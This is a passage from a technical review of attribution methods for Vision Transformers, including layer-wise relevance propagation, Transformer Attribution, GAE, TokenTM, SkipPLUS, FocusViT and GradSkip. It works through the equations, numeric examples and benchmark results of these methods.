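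In a network where neither term can be negative, each share lies between 0 and 1, so this instability can't occur. Chefer and colleagues encountered it when they propagated relevance through transformers, so they rescaled the relevance of the two branches.

### The product of attention and values

In O = AV, both the attention weights A and the values V depend on the image. If we hold A fixed, the operation is linear in V, and the epsilon rule passes the full relevance to V. If we hold V fixed, the rule likewise passes the full relevance to A, so doing both counts the relevance twice.

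For "dog" in the three-token example, the attention output is 0.8, the sum of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.9. The three values receive these amounts as relevance, and the three attention weights receive the same amounts again, for a total of 1.6. Adding the residual connection's 0.2 gives a total relevance of 1.8, although the class score was only 1.0. If all relevance went through attention in each of twelve blocks, the product of attention weights and values would alone multiply the total by 2¹², or 4,096. The residual connections keep the growth smaller than this but make it uneven, because relevance that passes through attention more often grows more.

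The dot product of queries and keys doubles relevance in the same way. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the z-plus rule has the same fault as the epsilon rule. To restore the total, one must decide how much relevance to assign to the attention weights. AttnLRP splits it equally between the weights and the values, while CP-LRP assigns it all to the values.

### Softmax

The softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights that are never zero. If all 197 scores in a row are zero, every weight is 1/197. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore has no root to use as a reference, and part of each weight, like a bias, does not depend on the scores.

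With two tokens, for example, attention scores of 1 and 0 give softmax weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has relevance 0.73 and the second has none, linearising the softmax at these scores assigns relevance 0.20 to the first score and 0 to the second, and leaves 0.53 unassigned. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the relevances of the scores become 0.39 and −0.20. The softmax depends only on differences between scores. The linearised rule multiplies by the scores themselves, so the relevances also depend on an offset that has no effect on the network.

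Passing each weight's relevance unchanged to its own score would avoid the loss. But a score of zero can produce a substantial weight, and the next step back would then divide that score's relevance by the sum of the products that formed the score, which is zero. Spreading the leftover relevance evenly over the scores, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov did for translation models in 2021, can also lead to division by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried both methods on the language model Llama 2, with a passage about Mount Everest. Relevance values reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, both positive and negative, and the maps resembled random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

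### LayerNorm

LayerNorm cancels any rescaling of a whole token, so shrinking every entry of the token by 1% has practically no effect on the output. A method that scores each entry by the effect of shrinking it slightly will therefore produce scores that sum to almost zero.

The exact amount follows from a short calculation. Leave out the learned scale and shift, and let the token have mean 0 and variance v. An output is then x/√(v + ε), where ε is LayerNorm's own small constant. Gradient times input has two parts. Changing x alone would account for the whole output. Changing the denominator along with it takes away the fraction v/(v + ε). What remains is

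1 − v/(v + ε) = ε/(v + ε)

Achtibat and colleagues take this result from the 2022 work that introduced CP-LRP, and they put the loss at 99% for v = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The formula gives a greater loss for these values, since only about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

Inside a block, residual connections carry some relevance past the LayerNorms. The last LayerNorm of ViT-B/16, between the twelfth block and the classifier, has no residual connection around it, so the total relevance collapses almost as soon as the backward pass begins. Individual entries of the CLS vector can still have large relevance values, but the positive and negative ones cancel. A heatmap computed from them can look convincing because, as Nishankar and colleagues observe, a map whose values sum to zero still has a brightest point, which may well lie on the object.

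The usual remedy, used in both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, is to treat the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. It is easy to miss some layers when applying this correction. In timm, a widely used library of image models, some normalisation layers define their own computation, so correcting the general layer type does not affect them, and no error appears. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a check that stops the program if any normalisation layer runs uncorrected.

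### GELU and negative activations

The rules for ReLU networks can rely on activations never being negative. In a transformer, GELU outputs go down to about −0.17, and LayerNorm outputs, which enter the query, key and value maps and the first layer of each MLP, can be much more negative.

When an activation is negative, a negative weight contributes positively to the result and a positive weight contributes negatively. Suppose two activations are both −1, with weights −3 and 1. The contributions are again 3 and −1, but now the input with the negative weight supports the result. Montavon and colleagues wrote the z-plus rule with positive weights, aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺, which is equivalent to using positive contributions as long as activations are positive. Here it drops the first input and gives all the relevance to the second, which opposed the result. The gamma rule has the same weakness when it boosts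 positive weights, as in the form Nishankar and colleagues use. With γ = 0.25 and relevance 2, it gives 3.43 and −1.43, so it enlarges the two opposing values when it should reduce them. Chefer and colleagues avoid both errors by using the sign of the contribution instead of the sign of the weight, as do Achtibat and colleagues.

GELU also isn't monotonic. Below about −0.75, a more negative input produces an output closer to zero. At an input of −1, the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so gradient times input would turn a relevance of 1 at the output into −0.52 at the input, changing support into opposition within a single neuron. Achtibat and colleagues pass the relevance through unchanged, reasoning that when a function has only one input, all the relevance must go to that input.

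### The first attempts

According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ding, Liu, Luan and Sun were the first to apply LRP to attention layers, in a 2017 analysis of machine translation. They used the standard rule on matrix products, which double-counts relevance, and apparently passed relevance through the softmax unchanged. They did not discuss the softmax separately, so this last point is an inference from how they treated other nonlinear functions.

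Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to find out which attention heads matter in translation Transformers. They started from the score of the most likely output word and measured how much relevance reached each head in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Their networks used ReLU, so GELU was not a problem. In every layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest. Most of these also concentrated their attention on single words. The clear exception was the top head in the first layer, which had a low average maximum attention weight, so ranking heads by how sharply they attend would have missed it. This head pointed to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in a sentence 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up only of very common words.

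This method is called partial LRP because the backward pass stops at the attention heads, before reaching the input. Chefer and colleagues criticise it for giving only partial information. That matters for producing a heatmap, but Voita and colleagues only needed to compare heads. Relevance must still pass through the layers above each head, so stopping early does not avoid the difficulties of propagating it through them.

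The ranking got some independent support from a pruning experiment. Voita and colleagues attached a gate to each head and trained the network further with a penalty on open gates, which switched off the heads it needed least. (Chefer and colleagues write that the relevance scores were used for this pruning, but the gates were learned separately.) On English–Russian news translation, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. The last heads to be removed were mostly those with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, and LRP had ranked heads of these kinds highly. This is decent evidence that LRP can pick out important heads. It is little evidence that LRP can divide a score correctly among 196 patches, where relevance has to pass through every layer and the amounts matter as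 well as the order.

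## How did Chefer, Gur and Wolf combine relevance with gradients?

Voita and colleagues stopped the backward pass at the attention heads, but Chefer and colleagues continued it through every block. They multiplied the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, then chained the results from block to block as rollout does. Their heatmap comes from this chained result, not from the relevance that reaches the pixels. Later papers call the method Transformer Attribution.

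### The backward pass

The pass starts with a relevance of 1 for the class we want to explain, which need not be the predicted class, and 0 for every other class. The total relevance is therefore 1 whatever the class score is.

Linear layers follow the z-plus rule, applied to the sign of the whole contribution, so they can never turn positive relevance into negative relevance.

Negative relevance can still arise where the network adds or multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, namely at residual connections and matrix products. There the method first applies the basic proportional rule to each of the two inputs, u and v. In their first lemma, Chefer and colleagues prove that this preserves the total for a sum but doubles it for a matrix product. They then rescale. Let S be the incoming total, and let Sᵤ and Sᵥ be the totals that the basic rule gives to u and v. The new relevance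 of each entry of u is

R̄ᵤ = Rᵤ · |Sᵤ| / (|Sᵤ| + |Sᵥ|) · S / Sᵤ

and v has the same formula with the letters exchanged. The middle fraction is u's share of the total. The two shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the rescaled totals add up to S and neither falls below 0 or exceeds S. This is their second lemma.

For a matrix product, Sᵤ and Sᵥ both equal S, so the formula halves every relevance. AttnLRP's equal split gives the same values at this step, apart from its small stabiliser. Achtibat and colleagues still object that the normalisation doesn't follow from deep Taylor decomposition.

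The normalisation has an odder effect at residual sums. In the earlier example, where the old content is 100 and the update is −99, the basic rule gives relevances of 100 and −99. The normalisation divides both by 199 and reverses the sign of the second, giving 0.503 and 0.497. This stops the relevances from exploding, but the update now appears to support the result about as much as the old content does, even though it cancelled nearly all of that content.

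The lemma also bounds only the total relevance of each branch, not the individual values. Suppose a token has two entries, with old content (100, −99), update (−99, 100) and a relevance of 1 on each entry of the result. Each branch then has a total relevance of 1, so the rescaling factor is 1 and the individual relevance values of 100 and −99 stay unchanged.

Neither lemma covers softmax or LayerNorm. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the method passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, which preserves the total but risks the division by zero described earlier. The basic proportional rule would lose almost all the relevance at a LayerNorm, so keeping the total at 1 also requires treating that layer separately.

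### From attention matrices to a heatmap

When the pass is complete, every head in every block has a matrix R with the relevance of each attention weight. Ordinary backpropagation supplies a second matrix of the same shape, ∇A, with the gradient of the class score with respect to each weight. The method combines the two within each block:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) specifies that negative values are set to zero before averaging across heads. If one head has 1 and another has −1 for the same pair of tokens, the −1 becomes 0 and the average is 0.5, whereas averaging first would give 0.

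The method then multiplies the twelve matrices, from the last block down to the first, and takes the CLS row. The row's 196 patch entries form a grid, as in an attention map. Bilinear interpolation enlarges this grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring values. The enlarged map may look detailed, but it is built from only one number per patch.

The formula replaces the attention weights in rollout, which makes the influence of the identity matrix harder to predict. In rollout, the identity and the attention weights always have the same total in each row. The entries of ∇A ⊙ R have no fixed total, so the balance depends on the size of the gradients. Chefer and colleagues note in a later paper that, in a version with attention weights in place of R, the gradients typically make the values small, which leaves the identity with more influence.

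This affects how much of the attention graph the map really uses. Write the matrices of two blocks as I + E₁ and I + E₂. Their product is

I + E₁ + E₂ + E₁E₂

If the rows of E₁ and E₂ sum to much less than 1, the last term is negligible. The heatmap is then close to a plain sum of the CLS rows from all the blocks, and routes that pass through a second patch before reaching CLS contribute little.

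### The dog score, worked through

In the last layer of the three-token example, 0.8 of the "dog" score of 1.0 comes from attention and 0.2 from the residual connection. The starting relevance of 1 splits in the same proportions, and normalisation doesn't change the split because both parts are positive. Where the attention weights are multiplied by the values, half of the 0.8 goes to the weights. The score is a weighted sum of the tokens' values for "dog", so the gradient for each weight is its token's value.

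| | CLS | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Relevance of the weight | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | −0.4 | 3 |
| Relevance × gradient | 0.025 | 0.04 | 1.35 |

Adding the identity raises the CLS entry to 1.025, but this entry is then left out of the heatmap. Patch 2 gets a much higher value than patch 1, which is right for "dog" and the reverse of the raw attention weights. But patch 1 still gets a positive value, even though it lowers the dog score. Its relevance and gradient are both negative, so their product is positive, and the step that should remove negative evidence leaves it in.

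For "cat", the products are 0.025, 1.0 and 0.15. Patch 1 now ranks first, so the map is class-specific. Patch 2 counts against "cat" but gets 15% of the highest patch value, enough to be faintly visible.

The example also shows that the method conserves total relevance only until it multiplies by the gradient. Before that step, the attention weights hold 0.4 of the relevance, the values 0.4 and the residual connection 0.2, for a total of 1. Afterwards, the products sum to 1.415 for "dog" and 1.175 for "cat", although both classes score 1.0. Rescaling the model's readout to double every class score would also double the gradients and the products, but the relevances would stay the same.

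Mondal and Jagtap credit the method with conserving relevance throughout the network. The backward pass aims to do this, but the values in the heatmap no longer add up to the class score or any other fixed total. Readers can compare patches within a map, but if one patch has a value of 0.04 in one map and another has 0.08 in a different map, they can infer little about which contributed more to its class.

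### Is the map a squared relevance?

Achtibat and colleagues object that the method approximates the mean of the squared relevance across the attention heads. Squaring removes the sign that distinguishes support from opposition, and the squared values don't add up to the score, whereas LRP's relevance values are supposed to.

The example bears them out almost exactly. Let a be a token's attention weight and g its gradient. The relevance of the weight is R = ½ag, so g = 2R/a, and the product is

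gR = 2R²/a

This can't be negative, because attention weights are always positive. Squaring also exaggerates differences. Patch 2's relevance is 4.5 times patch 1's in absolute value, but its value in the map is about 34 times as large. Squaring alone would make the ratio about 20, and dividing by the attention weight increases it further because patch 2 receives less attention.

A real network departs from this formula because relevance and gradients are computed by different rules. Suppose the attention output has two entries, 3 and −1, and the class score is their sum. The z-plus rule gives all the relevance to the first entry. A token with the value (1, −2) then has positive relevance, because its first entry adds to the 3, but its gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. The product is negative, so the method removes the token, which is correct because the token lowers the score. A token with the value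 (−1, 2) has negative relevance and a positive gradient, so the method removes it too, even though it raises the score.

The step labelled ⁺ removes the entries where relevance and gradient have opposite signs. These overlap only partly with the entries that oppose the class, and the size of the overlap in a trained Vision Transformer would have to be measured.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) asked, in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, why methods of this kind keep only positive values. They trace this practice to Chefer and colleagues' remark that positive products resemble positive relevance. Their tests multiplied attention weights by gradients, without relevance, so they give some indirect evidence on whether to keep only positive values but don't test Transformer Attribution itself.

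When Cui and colleagues kept the signs of the gradients, maps for photographs with two kinds of animal were positive on the animal being explained and negative on the other. They also had less background noise than when only positive gradients were kept. On photographs with a single object, the signed maps failed to cover the object. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes then rely on the same region, so there is no other object to receive the negative values. When they used the absolute value of the gradient, the maps marked objects but no longer distinguished between classes.

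If relevance and gradient nearly always had the same sign, Transformer Attribution would keep almost every entry and should behave much like the absolute-value version. But in the two-object photographs that Chefer and colleagues show, the maps for the two classes differ clearly. This suggests that the signs disagree often enough for the removal step to matter, and that the three-token example overstates the problem. Both papers rely on selected images, so I wouldn't put much weight on this inference.

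Chefer, Gur and Wolf do not appear to have answered the squared-relevance objection in print. *Revisiting LRP* (2025), by Chefer and Wolf with Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, addresses a different fault, that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore position embeddings.

### The experiments on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a pretrained ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. For the masking tests, they removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in the order given by each map, and measured how often the model still classified the images correctly. The score is the area under the accuracy curve. A lower score is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because a good map should make accuracy fall sharply, and a higher score is better when the least relevant are removed first.

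To test localisation, Chefer, Gur and Wolf used 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines, covering 445 categories. They counted every pixel above a map's average value as part of the object. They then computed the mean intersection over union (mIoU), where intersection over union is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
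|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.1 | 55.42 |
| GradCAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

GradCAM was designed for convolutional networks, where it weights feature maps by their gradients. Chefer and colleagues adapted it by treating the CLS row of each head in the last block as a feature map. Partial LRP here means the relevance of the last block's attention weights.

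Transformer Attribution did best in every column. Chefer and colleagues call its lead in the masking tests large, which fits the first column better than the second, where rollout is only about one point behind. The size of its lead in localisation also depends on the cut-off. With mean average precision, which needs no cut-off, its lead over rollout falls from 6.5 points to 1.3 (86.03 against 84.76).

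LRP propagated to the pixels gave a ranking that was close to useless. Removing the most relevant pixels first reduced the model's performance about as much as removing the least relevant first. But this baseline used the classic rules, without the normalisation at sums and products. CP-LRP and AttnLRP did not exist yet, so the result is not evidence against them. Achtibat and colleagues left Transformer Attribution out of their later comparison because they had seen numerical instabilities in preliminary experiments, so neither paper compares it directly with AttnLRP.

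Chefer and colleagues also repeated the masking tests with maps for the true class instead of the predicted one. The two maps differ only for images the model misclassifies. Transformer Attribution improved slightly, to 16.04 and 55.04, while partial LRP stayed at 19.64 and 50.49. In photographs showing a dog with a cat or an elephant with a zebra, only Transformer Attribution and GradCAM produced clearly different maps for the two classes.

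A further experiment used BERT, a text model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared the highlighted words with passages that people had marked as reasons for the classification. Transformer Attribution again scored best. Chefer and colleagues point out that the test unfairly favored partial LRP, which highlighted both positive and negative words. Because the annotators had marked whole sentences, highlighting both kinds increased the overlap. They also noticed that BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less" and that the two pieces supported opposite classifications, which a map without class-specific values would not have shown.

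### Which component does the work?

Chefer and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the method:

| Version | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Second block only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Using the last block alone gives most of the full method's performance, while using the second block alone does worse than raw attention from the last block on all three measures. Multiplying the matrices of all twelve blocks adds only about two points of mIoU over the last block alone. One would expect this if the identity dominates the product and the last block supplies the largest terms. The last block also avoids any problems caused by propagating relevance through an attention softmax, because the method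 reads the relevance of that block's attention weights before the backward pass has crossed one.

Together, the two tables show roughly where the improvement over raw attention comes from. Within the last block, mIoU is 46.37 for attention weights, 57.94 for their relevance under the classic rules, and 59.93 for relevance multiplied by gradient. Using all the blocks raises it to 61.95. Replacing attention with relevance accounts for about three quarters of the gain in mIoU and roughly 60% of the gain in each masking test. The next step, from 57.94 to 59.93, is harder to interpret because it both adds the gradient and changes the propagation rules.

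In the three-token example, replacing the gradient with attention weights changes the products for "dog" to 0.01, −0.05 and 0.135, so the method would correctly remove patch 1. On real images, however, this version scored slightly worse than the full method. Either the sign error is rare in practice or it hardly affects the scores on these tests. The second explanation is quite possible because each ImageNet photograph has a single label and often a single main object.

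None of the ablations removes the relevance but keeps the gradient, so they can't show whether propagating relevance is necessary once the gradient is available. Chefer, Gur and Wolf made that change in their later paper, replacing R with the attention weights themselves. In the example, this gives 0.1, −0.2 and 0.9, and patch 1 drops out. In their description of the original code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, they say the first paper's results still hold without LRP. If so, relevance and gradients may be largely interchangeable here, perhaps because either can identify the heads that matter for the class.

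## Can gradients and attention weights do without relevance rules?

### Attention times gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf replaced relevance with attention weights because they wanted a method for networks that Transformer Attribution couldn't handle, such as models that answer questions about a picture and in which text tokens attend to image regions. The new method also needs much less code. A few hooks can record the attention weights and their gradients, whereas LRP, as Chefer and colleagues note, requires a custom version of every layer. Later papers call the method GAE, after the title *Generic Attention-model Explainability*.

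In each block, GAE computes

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

and updates a matrix R, which starts as the identity:

R ← R + ĀR

The update multiplies R by I + Ā, so GAE chains the blocks as Transformer Attribution does. The CLS row of the final R gives the heatmap.

In the last layer of the three-token example, attention times gradient equals attention weight times value, which is each token's exact contribution to the score. GAE then sets the negative contributions to zero.

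| Class | Contributions of patches 1 and 2 | Transformer Attribution | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | −0.2, 0.9 | 0.04, 1.35 | 0, 0.9 |
| "Cat" | 1.0, −0.3 | 1.0, 0.15 | 1.0, 0 |

The GAE maps are class-specific and do not have the earlier method's sign error. Attention weights are never negative, so the product of a weight and its gradient has the gradient's sign. But GAE sets negative products to zero, so a patch that lowers the dog score looks the same on the map as a patch that has no effect on the score.

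With more than one block, the chained products stop being exact contributions. Suppose CLS attends to patch 1 with weight a in the later block, patch 1 attends to patch 2 with weight b in the earlier block, and this route adds abv to the score. The gradient for b is av, because it already includes everything after the earlier block. Each weight times its gradient equals abv, so chaining the two gives (abv)². A route that adds 0.1 to the score gets only 0.01 in the map. If CLS reads patch 2 directly in the earlier block and keeps the information through its residual connection, its contribution isn't squared, so the map favours direct routes.

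Dropping LRP made little difference in the masking tests on ViT-Base. When the least relevant pixels were masked first (higher is better), GAE scored 54.61 and Transformer Attribution 54.16. When the most relevant pixels were masked first (lower is better), GAE scored 17.32 and Transformer Attribution 17.03. Chefer and colleagues also added LRP relevance back into GAE on LXMERT, a question-answering model for images and text. This lowered the least-relevant-first score for images from 63.24 to 62.41 and left the most-relevant-first score at 51.10. They recommended dropping LRP, given the work it takes to implement.

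In *Token Transformation Matters* (2024), Wu, Duan and colleagues compared the two methods on DeiT, a Vision Transformer with a more efficient training recipe, and found almost equal overlap with object outlines (61.56 mIoU for GAE, 61.02 for Transformer Attribution). GAE did better in the masking tests on DeiT, most clearly on the small images of CIFAR-100. But when they measured class probabilities on ViT-Base and ViT-Large instead, Transformer Attribution did better in three of four comparisons. Relevance therefore seems unnecessary for weighting the entries of attention matrices, which is how Transformer Attribution uses it. None of these tests checked whether the values in a map add up to the class score.

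### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM averages the gradients before using them. In a convolutional network, it multiplies each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. Chefer and colleagues apply it to the heads of the last attention layer. If aₕ is the part of head h's CLS row that covers the patches, and y is the class score,

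map = (Σₕ αₕaₕ)⁺,  αₕ = mean over patches of ∂y/∂aₕ

Each head gets a single number, so the class can only change how the heads are blended. In the three-token example, which has one head, the gradients of the two patches for "dog" are −0.4 and 3. Their average is 1.3, which gives a map of 0.65 and 0.39. For "cat", the average is 0.5 and the map is 0.25 and 0.15. Both maps are the attention weights multiplied by the average gradient, so both rank patch 1 first. GAE avoids this by giving every attention weight its own gradient.

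A version closer to the convolutional method uses the patch tokens as the feature maps, which gives 768 maps on a 14 × 14 grid in ViT-B/16. Taking these maps from the output of the last block, as one would from the last convolutional layer, produces an empty map, because the classifier uses only the final state of CLS. Changing the final state of a patch token therefore has no effect on the score, so the gradient with respect to that state is zero.

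The last useful place to apply Grad-CAM is the input to the final block, where the patch tokens still supply keys and values to CLS. In earlier blocks, each token is closer to the content of its own patch, but more computation separates it from the score, and a single average gradient per channel has to represent patches that play quite different roles. Networks that average their patch tokens before classifying don't have the zero-gradient problem. A published Grad-CAM score for a Vision Transformer therefore means little without knowing which layer and which activations it came from.

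### TokenTM: the tokens behind the weights

Wu and colleagues argue that attention-based methods leave out the tokens that the weights multiply. A patch's contribution also depends on how much the value map shrinks or enlarges its token, so a background patch with a high weight can contribute less than an object with a low weight.

Their method, TokenTM, compares each token eⱼ as it enters a block with its version ẽⱼ after a head's value map and output projection. It gives the token a weight made up of two factors:

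wⱼ = (‖ẽⱼ‖ / ‖eⱼ‖) · exp(cos(eⱼ, ẽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(eₖ, ẽₖ))

The first factor is the change in length. The second is larger for tokens that keep their direction. The matrix for an attention layer is then

U = I + mean over heads of (∇A)⁺ ⊙ (A · diag(w))

where ∇A is the gradient of the class probability. Each MLP gets a simpler matrix, I + diag(w). TokenTM multiplies all these matrices together, starting from the lengths of the network's input tokens.

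The criticism is fair for raw attention and rollout, but less fair for GAE. Token i receives the sum of Aᵢⱼẽⱼ over all j, so the gradient for Aᵢⱼ is the dot product of ẽⱼ with the gradient at token i. A longer ẽⱼ therefore already produces a larger gradient, and TokenTM multiplies by the length again. TokenTM also treats a token as more important if it keeps its direction, although a block may make a token useful for the class by changing its direction.

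The direction factor also has the side effect of shrinking each attention update relative to the identity. Its values sum to 1 over all 197 tokens, so they average about 0.005, and the formula as printed makes each update about 200 times smaller. The matrices for the MLPs hardly differ from the identity, and routes through a second patch contribute very little.

On DeiT, TokenTM reached 64.22 mIoU, against 61.56 for GAE. The masking tests on ImageNet were much closer, at 58.12 against 57.53 with the least relevant pixels first and 15.75 against 15.88 with the most relevant first. An ablation on ViT-Base shows where the performance comes from:

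| Version | mIoU | Least relevant first | Most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No combination of layers | 33.42 | 44.92 | 31.95 |
| Layers combined | 58.34 | 55.25 | 16.98 |
| Token lengths added | 59.59 | 55.03 | 16.28 |
| Directions added | 60.29 | 55.42 | 16.18 |

Combining the layers, as GAE already does, accounts for about 25 of the 27 points of mIoU. The token measurements the method is named after add the other two or so.

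Wu and colleagues also tested stopping the combination early. The first three blocks gave 42.99 mIoU, the first six 48.66, the first nine 51.11 and all twelve 60.29. The last three blocks added more than the six before them. Every version included the first block, so the experiment can't show whether the early blocks help or hurt the result.

### SkipPLUS and FocusViT: leaving out early layers

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) left out the early blocks when applying DecompX, a method developed for text that splits each token into contributions from the inputs and carries these forward through the network. The maps were noisy when DecompX started at the first layers of a Vision Transformer, and considerably cleaner when it started later.

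They also found that methods that multiply one matrix per layer, as rollout does, can fail when the entries are small, because the product can shrink almost to zero. On ViT-Base, a text method called ALTI combined with rollout returned maps that were nearly all zeros and did worse than a random ranking. GAE did not have this problem on any of the models they tested.

Their remedy is to add instead of multiply. Let f_l be the part of the network from block l to the class score, x_l the tokens that enter it, and E any explanation method. Then

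SkipPLUS = Σ E(f_l, x_l),  for l from the middle block to the last

PLUS is the version that starts at the first block. For ViT-B/16, SkipPLUS runs the explanation six times, each time treating the tokens at a later block as the input, and adds the six maps. Mehri and colleagues chose to start SkipPLUS at the middle layer after dropping the starting layers one at a time, which left the first and middle layers as the two natural starting points.

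The team tested the methods on a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, the larger EVA model and a ViT-Base for bone X-rays. They masked a patch by removing its token from the input rather than painting over its pixels. DecompX with SkipPLUS outperformed the other methods, except on EVA when patches were inserted in order of relevance. In that test it was competitive with AttCAT, which multiplies tokens by their gradients and by the attention they receive, then adds the results over all layers. The main results are plotted as radar charts, which show the ranking more clearly than the size of the gaps.

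A cleaner map may also be a less complete explanation. By the middle of the network, each token has taken in information from other patches, but SkipPLUS still draws the token's relevance at its original position. The noise from the early layers may partly reflect real mixing that a full explanation would have to trace. High-norm background tokens are a particular concern because, in the OpenCLIP model that Jiang and colleagues studied, they emerged around layer 6, about where SkipPLUS begins.

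Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, let data choose the starting block. They try different starting points on a validation set and keep the one with the best insertion or deletion score. The maps themselves resemble GAE's, except that heads with larger gradients get more weight:

map for one block = Σₕ wₕ (Aₕ ⊙ ∇Aₕ)⁺,  wₕ = Σ|∇Aₕ| / Σₖ Σ|∇Aₖ|

Adding the maps from the chosen block onward gives the explanation. It takes about 12% longer than rollout.

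The printed formula has a sign problem. It defines ∇A as the gradient of the loss, but the usual classification loss falls as the evidence for the correct class grows, so keeping the positive products would keep the evidence against that class. Elsewhere, Ali and colleagues describe the gradients as those of the class scores, which is presumably what they intended.

They tested FocusViT on a ViT-Base fine-tuned for five datasets of flowers, dogs, pets, indoor scenes and assorted objects. The main measure was faithfulness correlation, which compares the relevance of sets of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. FocusViT scored highest on every dataset, but the scores were low:

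| Dataset | FocusViT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Dogs | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Objects | 0.156 | 0.015 |
| Pets | 0.064 | 0.024 |

A perfect correlation would be 1, so even the best map correlated only weakly with the measured changes. Ali and colleagues also claim that FocusViT's maps are sparser, but they treat lower sparseness values as better even though they describe the measure as one of concentration. By that description, FocusViT's low values mean its maps are more spread out.

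The comparison included LIME, SHAP, LRP, Grad-CAM and rollout, but not SkipPLUS, GAE or TokenTM. It also had no version of the method with a fixed starting block, so the results don't show whether choosing the block on validation data works better than starting in the middle.

### GradSkip: heads and residual paths

Rollout gives every head the same weight and assumes each token keeps half of itself in every block. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) replaces both assumptions with values computed for each image. Its method, GradSkip, is a form of relevance propagation, but it uses gradients and attention instead of LRP's rules for individual layers.

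Each head gets a score for where it attends and another for how sharply. Write ∇Oⱼ for the gradient of the class score with respect to token j at the output of the block. The first score is

gₕ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aₕ,ᵢⱼ ‖∇Oⱼ‖

which is high for a head that attends to tokens with large gradients. GradSkip sets this score to zero for any head below 25% of the block's highest. The second score is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a few weights dominate. The method rescales each set of scores to sum to 1 over the heads and averages the two. A head with 0.7 on the first score and 0.4 on the second gets a weight of 0.55.

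The first score uses the tokens' gradients, not the head's, so gₕ doesn't measure how the score would respond to a change in that head's output. A head that fails the 25% threshold also keeps half of its second score, so the filter weakens heads without removing them.

Relevance then moves back one block at a time:

R_(l−1) = β W̃ᵀR_l + (1 − β) R_l

The first term sends relevance to other patches through the weighted attention matrix W̃, which also takes the lengths of the tokens into account. The second leaves relevance where it is, to represent the residual connection. The split between them is

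β = Σ|∇O_l · O_l| / Σ(|∇O_l · O_l| + |∇O_l · O_(l−1)|)

where O_l is the output of the block, O_(l−1) is its input, and the sums run over every entry of every patch token.

Buratti and colleagues say a block that mostly copies its input will send most of its relevance through the residual path. The formula doesn't do this, because O_l already contains the copied input. If a block changes nothing, O_l equals O_(l−1) and β is exactly one half, the same split as in rollout. β approaches zero only when the block cancels its input. If the input is a single entry of 1 and the update is −0.9, the output is 0.1 and β is about 0.09, so GradSkip assigns 91% of the relevance to the residual path even though the update erased most of the old content. Comparing the input with the update alone would avoid both errors.

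GradSkip also ignores CLS and starts from the patch tokens at the end of the last block. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that this may discard useful information in networks that classify from CLS. The problem is worse if the method is taken literally, because those patch tokens have zero gradient in such networks, which makes the starting relevance zero divided by zero. They must therefore have taken the gradients from somewhere else or used a network that averages its patch tokens. They plan to release the code after publication, which should show which they did.

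Buratti and colleagues compared GradSkip with other methods themselves, using ViT-Base and DeiT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images and a set of blood-cell images. With two faithfulness measures and three ways of filling in masked pixels, this gave 24 comparisons. GradSkip did best in 21 and tied in two. In the other, Finer-CAM, a recent variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly better (0.13 against 0.14, where lower is better). The claim of best faithfulness therefore covers only the methods in their table, which include Transformer Attribution but not GAE, TokenTM, SkipPLUS, FocusViT or any LibraGrad version.

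The claim of over 14 times fewer operations depends on the comparison chosen. The figures below are for one map on ViT-Base, in billions of operations, with the ImageNet insertion–deletion score for masking with the mean colour:

| Method | Operations (billions) | Insertion–deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 69.39 | 0.45 |
| MUTEX | 1,002.55 | 0.43 |
| TIS | 17,808.70 | 0.42 |
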